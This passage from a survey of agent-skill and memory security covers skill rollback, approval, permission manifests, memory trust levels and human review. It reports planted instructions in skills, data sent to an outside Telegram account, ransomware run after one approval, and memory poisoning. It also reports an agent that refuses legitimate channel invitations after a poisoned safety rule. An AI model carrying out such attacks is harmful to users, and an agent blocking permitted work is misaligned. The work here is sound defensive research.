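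These requirements follow from how the failures happen. There seems to be no published test of a complete withdrawal system for skills that agents write. SafeEvolve already records each skill's origin, but it retires skills individually, after they have caused harm or become too risky.

Rollback can also be incomplete. Copilot's rewind command restores earlier files, but it has a limit on how much it saves in each turn. A November 2026 release made it list the files it cannot restore. Agent Plugins 1.0 requires agents to preserve a plugin's data folder across updates, and that folder can hold installed packages and generated code. An operator who replaces a bad version with an older one may therefore also need to clear the folder.

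Restoring the skills doesn't undo what the agent did with them. The outsider still has the diagnostic files from both deployments, so the operator has to replace any passwords they contained.

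## Who may write, approve and remove a skill

A matching hash shows that the agent is running the version of the deployment skill that a reviewer approved. It doesn't show what the approval allows, or whether the reviewer was the right person to give it. Oversight of an agent's memory means control over four decisions:

| Decision | In the deployment example |
|---|---|
| What may the agent write? | May it save steps that it took from a troubleshooting page? |
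| What may a stored item authorize? | May the saved skill cause the agent to send a file outside the company? |
| Who approves it? | Is the developer's word enough, or must the database's owner agree? |
| When does it leave the library? | Who suspends the skill once someone finds that the page was false? |

### Trusting a skill and permitting an action

A user can trust a skill's content, believing that its steps are honest and correct, without permitting the agent to carry out those steps in a particular setting. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), installation usually combines trust and permission. The user copies a folder, and the skill then works with whatever files, network access and passwords the agent already has. Even an honest skill can therefore widen what an agent does on the user's behalf.

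*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a real skill called "deep-work", which records periods of concentrated work and charts them. If a user asks for last week's chart, the agent only needs to read local records and draw it. But the skill also instructs the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with network settings and command history. Sending the report would be fine if the user had asked to share it, so permission depends on the request as well as the skill.

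Wu and colleagues call an action over-privileged if it is sensitive and either exceeds what the request authorizes or isn't needed to fulfil it. For an action a and a request p:

OverPriv(a, p) = sensitive(a) ∧ (¬authorized(a, p) ∨ unnecessary(a, p))

SkillScope tests whether an action is necessary by removing it and running the task again. It confirmed over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 real skills (9.6%). SkillScope generated the test tasks itself, so the figure doesn't measure how often users run into the problem. Read literally, this definition of necessity would also flag a backup before a deletion, because the deletion succeeds without one.

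### The case against small fixes

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, argue that the worst weaknesses of skills come from the SKILL.md format itself. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The format has no boundary between data and instructions.
2. A user approves a skill once, and the approval lasts.
3. The major marketplaces require no security review.
4. Better scanners and filters would leave all of this in place.
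5. Therefore small fixes alone cannot remove the most severe threats.

The lack of a boundary is clearest in the text of the skill. A well-built database query sends the command and the values separately, so the database can't run a value as a command. A skill consists entirely of instructions, and a malicious sentence carries the same authority as the rest. Defenses that rank trusted text above untrusted text don't help, because the skill is already trusted. The claim that there is no boundary is weaker for web pages that a skill fetches, because a product can treat those pages as untrusted. Li and colleagues agree that this needs no change to the format.

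A single approval can give a skill lasting permission, but products now limit this in different ways. In a December 2025 demonstration, a skill posing as a GIF converter downloaded and ran ransomware after one approval. Claude Code now offers optional file and network isolation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish approving one action from approving a whole session or longer. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) points out that a skill can still use a command without a new prompt once a user has chosen "always allow" for it.

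The premise about marketplaces is becoming outdated. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) reports that some now vet skills automatically and flag or hide suspicious ones. This vetting offers limited protection, since AIR's skill passed a review and every scanner the firm tried.

In their paper's summary, Li and colleagues start from the premise that nothing obliges a product to enforce what a skill declares. A skill's author can use an optional field to list the tools the skill may use. Claude Code applies this list when it authorizes tools, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, ignores it, so a limit that a reviewer saw in one product may not exist in another.

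Whether the conclusion follows depends on what counts as a small fix. Li and colleagues rate 9 of 19 threats as ones developers can mitigate without changing the format. Another 8 require a change to it, and 2 remain open problems: malicious instructions written into a skill, and copies that remain after a marketplace removes the original. The conclusion therefore fits the format better than any one deployment, since a company can stop its agent from sending data to strangers regardless of the format.

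A stricter format also has drawbacks. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, could perform only the operations on a reviewed list. Few people used them, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. Li and colleagues say plugins saw little use partly because they required programming and could not describe long procedures.

### Limits enforced outside the model

A model can ignore a sentence in a skill that forbids sending data out. A separate program that checks each tool call doesn't rely on the model to obey. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, describe such a program, which is unrelated to the drift checker of the same name:

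1. Each skill comes with a manifest, a list of permissions such as reading files or posting to the web. Each entry says whether to allow the action, ask the user or refuse, and can add limits such as "only in the project folder".
2. Before a tool call runs, SkillGuard translates it into a permission and looks for a matching entry.
3. If it finds none, or the call exceeds the limits, it asks the user or blocks the call.
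4. For a shell command, a small agent first works out what the command and its scripts would do. This step does depend on a model's judgement.

A user can approve an action once or for the session, and a session approval keeps the original limits.

The researchers tested SkillGuard on 50 skills with harmful instructions planted in them, either disguised as an ordinary step (contextual) or inserted bluntly (obvious). These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

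| Agent | Contextual, without → with SkillGuard | Obvious, without → with SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4-mini) | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% |
| Claude Code (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% |

Many attacks probably got through because the harmful step used a permission that the skill legitimately needed. For example, a skill that is allowed to post to the web can also post to an attacker. Pan and colleagues conclude that the riskiest permissions should be limited to lists of approved targets.

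The experiment approved every declared permission automatically, so a careful user might have stopped more attacks. But the researchers wrote the manifests from the clean versions of the skills. A dishonest publisher could write a manifest that declares every permission the attack needs, so someone other than the publisher has to approve it. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a stricter design in which a skill has only the permissions it declares and can't use the agent's.

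### Separate approval for writing and for use

Approval to store a skill means that its text is worth keeping, which is different from permission to take a particular action now. An agent can confuse the two if the approval is only text in its context. In the endorsement experiment by Xie and colleagues, a review skill's endorsement led four of five models to install the harmful skill in 97% to 100% of trials. The fifth, Claude Opus 4.6, installed it in 25%. The software around the model should therefore record who approved what, and the agent's reading of an earlier review shouldn't count as approval.

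Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, separate storage from use by giving each memory a trust level. From lowest to highest, the levels are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. Each kind of action then requires a minimum level:

| Action | Minimum level of the memory behind it |
|---|---|
| Reading | External |
| Navigating | User history |
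| Changing something outside the agent, buying, or changing credentials | User-confirmed |

Under these rules, the agent may save advice from a troubleshooting page and consult it later, but it may act on that advice to send a diagnostic file only if the user has confirmed the action. A memory with no record of its source counts as unknown.

### Authority that stays with the source

Trust levels are useless if an agent can raise them by rewriting a text. Xu and colleagues rule this out by giving each claim in memory no more authority than its least trusted source:

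auth(q) ≤ min { auth(o) : o is a source of q }

Suppose a skill combines a developer's instruction to restart a service with a diagnostic file's address taken from a web page. The restart step keeps the developer's authority, but the address still counts as external even if the agent rewords it. Because authority is assigned to each claim separately, one bad source doesn't disable the whole skill.

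Without a defense, 93.3% of attacks succeeded in one set of artificial test cases where a small model (Qwen2.5-14B) wrote the memories. No unauthorized high-risk action passed the gate in any of the tests. That result depends on the platform's records of sources, confirmations and risks being correct.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, develops the same idea under the name "origin-bound authority". Text from an untrusted source can come to look trustworthy when the agent summarizes it, a trusted tool repeats it, or an attacker plants several copies that seem to confirm one another. If an action's key value, such as a payee or an address, comes from untrusted memory, Louck's rule requires either confirmation from at least two independent trusted sources or a fresh, single-use approval from the user for that exact action.

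Louck wrote the rule in TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely, and had a program check every reachable state of a model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two sources. In all 3,270 states, no untrusted item caused a consequential action without the required confirmation. The program found violations when the gate judged memories by their content, when it judged them by a derivation record that rewriting could break, and when the system didn't fix each item's origin as it was written.

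A second check found that if a state of the model satisfies the safety property, no single step can break it. Louck extends this result to any number of memories and sessions with an argument by hand, so the machine-checked guarantee covers only the small model.

The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If an attacker controls a trusted tool, its output carries a trusted label. When attackers controlled two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. A real agent's software must also work out which memory supplied a value, which is given in the model. The guarantee covers only actions, not misleading answers. The rule would probably also miss a planted step such as "skip the backup", which contains no address or payee for the gate to check.

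In tests on eight models, disguised attacks of the three kinds succeeded 68% of the time without a defense and 47% of the time with a system that tracked derivations. With origin-bound authority, none of the 192 attempts of each kind succeeded, and the agent still completed every legitimate action that two trusted sources supported. Nobody has measured how often two trusted sources support a routine action. When they don't, the agent has to ask the user.

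### What a human reviewer sees

Users often can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do anything.

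Adding prompts can make this worse. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut prompts by 84%. Users then have more attention for the remaining prompts, provided someone has configured the sandbox correctly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often, so automatic approval doesn't always mean neglect.

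One reviewer could not read in full every skill that a busy agent writes, even though the agent would probably write fewer as its library filled up. In the Git hook episode described by Mao and colleagues, each agent wrote between 8 and 13 skills over 18 learning tasks. At that rate, an agent that does 50 tasks a day would write about 22 to 36 skills. Reading them at 15 minutes each would take 5.5 to 9 hours a day, without counting revisions.

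Skills kept on GitHub seem to change more slowly. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) found 6,955 commits that revised a skill in 855 projects, or about eight per project. Most revisions changed rules or procedures and few added commands, so a scanner that checks code would detect little. Of the 6,955 commits, 29% also changed files that configure the agent, compared with 10% of other commits. A reviewer who opens only the skill's folder would miss these configuration changes.

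No published study seems to measure how many unsafe skills human reviewers catch. The closest evidence is *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a class exercise with 11 respondents. Before the exercise, seven said that skills can do more than scripts, mostly in general terms. Afterwards, six gave more specific answers about what to check, such as the agent's behavior as well as the code. The survey recorded only what respondents said about auditing, so it doesn't show whether they caught unsafe skills.

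Human approval may be a weak safeguard. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites studies of older software which found that few users notice or understand the permission screens they see at installation. A direct test would give reviewers a large set of skills, a few of them altered, and record how many of those they catch, how many false alarms they raise and how long they take. Until someone runs such a test, operators can't know how well human approval works.

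### Safety rules that block legitimate work

If people can't review every skill, an agent could learn its own safety rules from the attacks it encounters. But like skills, those rules are stored for the agent to follow in later sessions, and they can be wrong.

In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) studied a defense called SED, which reads the record of a harmful run and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. They placed a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel in material that an agent read in a simulated Slack workspace. The agent did so, and SED correctly classified the run as harmful. But the rule it wrote was often too broad, treating adding people to channels as unsafe no matter who asked.

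| Measure (agent built on Nemotron) | Normal SED | After one poisoned run |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate invitations and membership changes completed | 50 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Repetitions with at least one wrong refusal | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Success on unrelated tasks | 100% | 100% |

The original attack still failed in all 60 attempts after the poisoning, so a test that measured only security would not have detected the damage. The agent completed 36% of the legitimate tasks in the first batch and 52% in a second, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Later harmless use brought the success rate back to about 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory.

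The attack works only if the agent first obeys the hidden instruction. Three other models (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3) resisted it, so SED had no harmful run to learn from. Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct ways to corrupt SED, such as forging evidence and flooding its memory, all of which failed. But SED sometimes made the same kind of mistake with no attacker present. Its judge marked legitimate acts, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful, which can produce a needlessly strict rule. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

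They tested two repairs. The first shows SED a similar legitimate request alongside the attack when SED writes the rule. The second is a gate that generates eight legitimate requests, checks whether the new rule would block them, and narrows the rule if so. The narrowed rule must still detect the original attack.

| Legitimate tasks completed | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 52% | 44% |
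| With a matched legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
| With the gate | 88% | 60% |

Neither repair is clearly better, and neither restores full use. In some cases, the agent refused requests from authorized users even though the rule correctly allowed them. Tests of a new safety rule therefore need to cover what the agent does as well as what the rule permits.

### Who may remove a stored item

Suspending an ordinary skill by mistake usually wastes some time, so a monitor or any user could reasonably be allowed to do it. SafeEvolve-UP's quarantine fits this approach, since a suspended skill can return. Removing a safety rule takes away protection, so someone other than the person or agent it blocks should make that decision. Otherwise, an attacker could get a rule removed by complaining that it interferes with work.

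Removal also has to reach every copy. Marketplaces removed the malicious skills within twelve hours of Zenity's report, but copies remained in other repositories. The SKILL.md format has no way to signal to installed copies that the publisher or marketplace has withdrawn the skill. A skill may also have written to AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, files of standing instructions that agents read at startup. Deleting the skill leaves those changes in place, so the operator has to restore the files as well.

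### What developers and OWASP advise

Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation, recommends reading a stranger's skill in full, including its scripts and links, and comparing each part with the stated purpose. OpenAI emphasizes sandboxes, approval policies and network controls for coding agents, according to *TRUSS* (2026). In its catalogue of agent skill risks, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, classifies the gap between what a user approves and what a skill can do as identity and privilege abuse.

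Anthropic's advice is mainly about which content to trust, and OpenAI's is mainly about what the agent is permitted to do. An operator needs both. Choosing a trusted source doesn't help if someone hijacks that source's account or the agent writes the skill itself, whereas a network limit applies wherever the skill came from. Li and colleagues report that the OWASP catalogue covers all seven of their threat categories, but they don't credit it with identifying which risks developers can fix without changing the format.

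Their own advice to developers is more demanding. They want every product to enforce declared limits, tie each approval to a hash of the skill's content, and ask the user before a skill changes the agent's memory or settings. Asking again after every edit would tire users, so they suggest requiring a new approval only when a change is large enough. But a single added sentence can redirect an agent, so it would be safer to require approval for any change in what the skill may do, such as sending data to a new destination. A program outside the model would enforce the old limits until someone approved the new ones.
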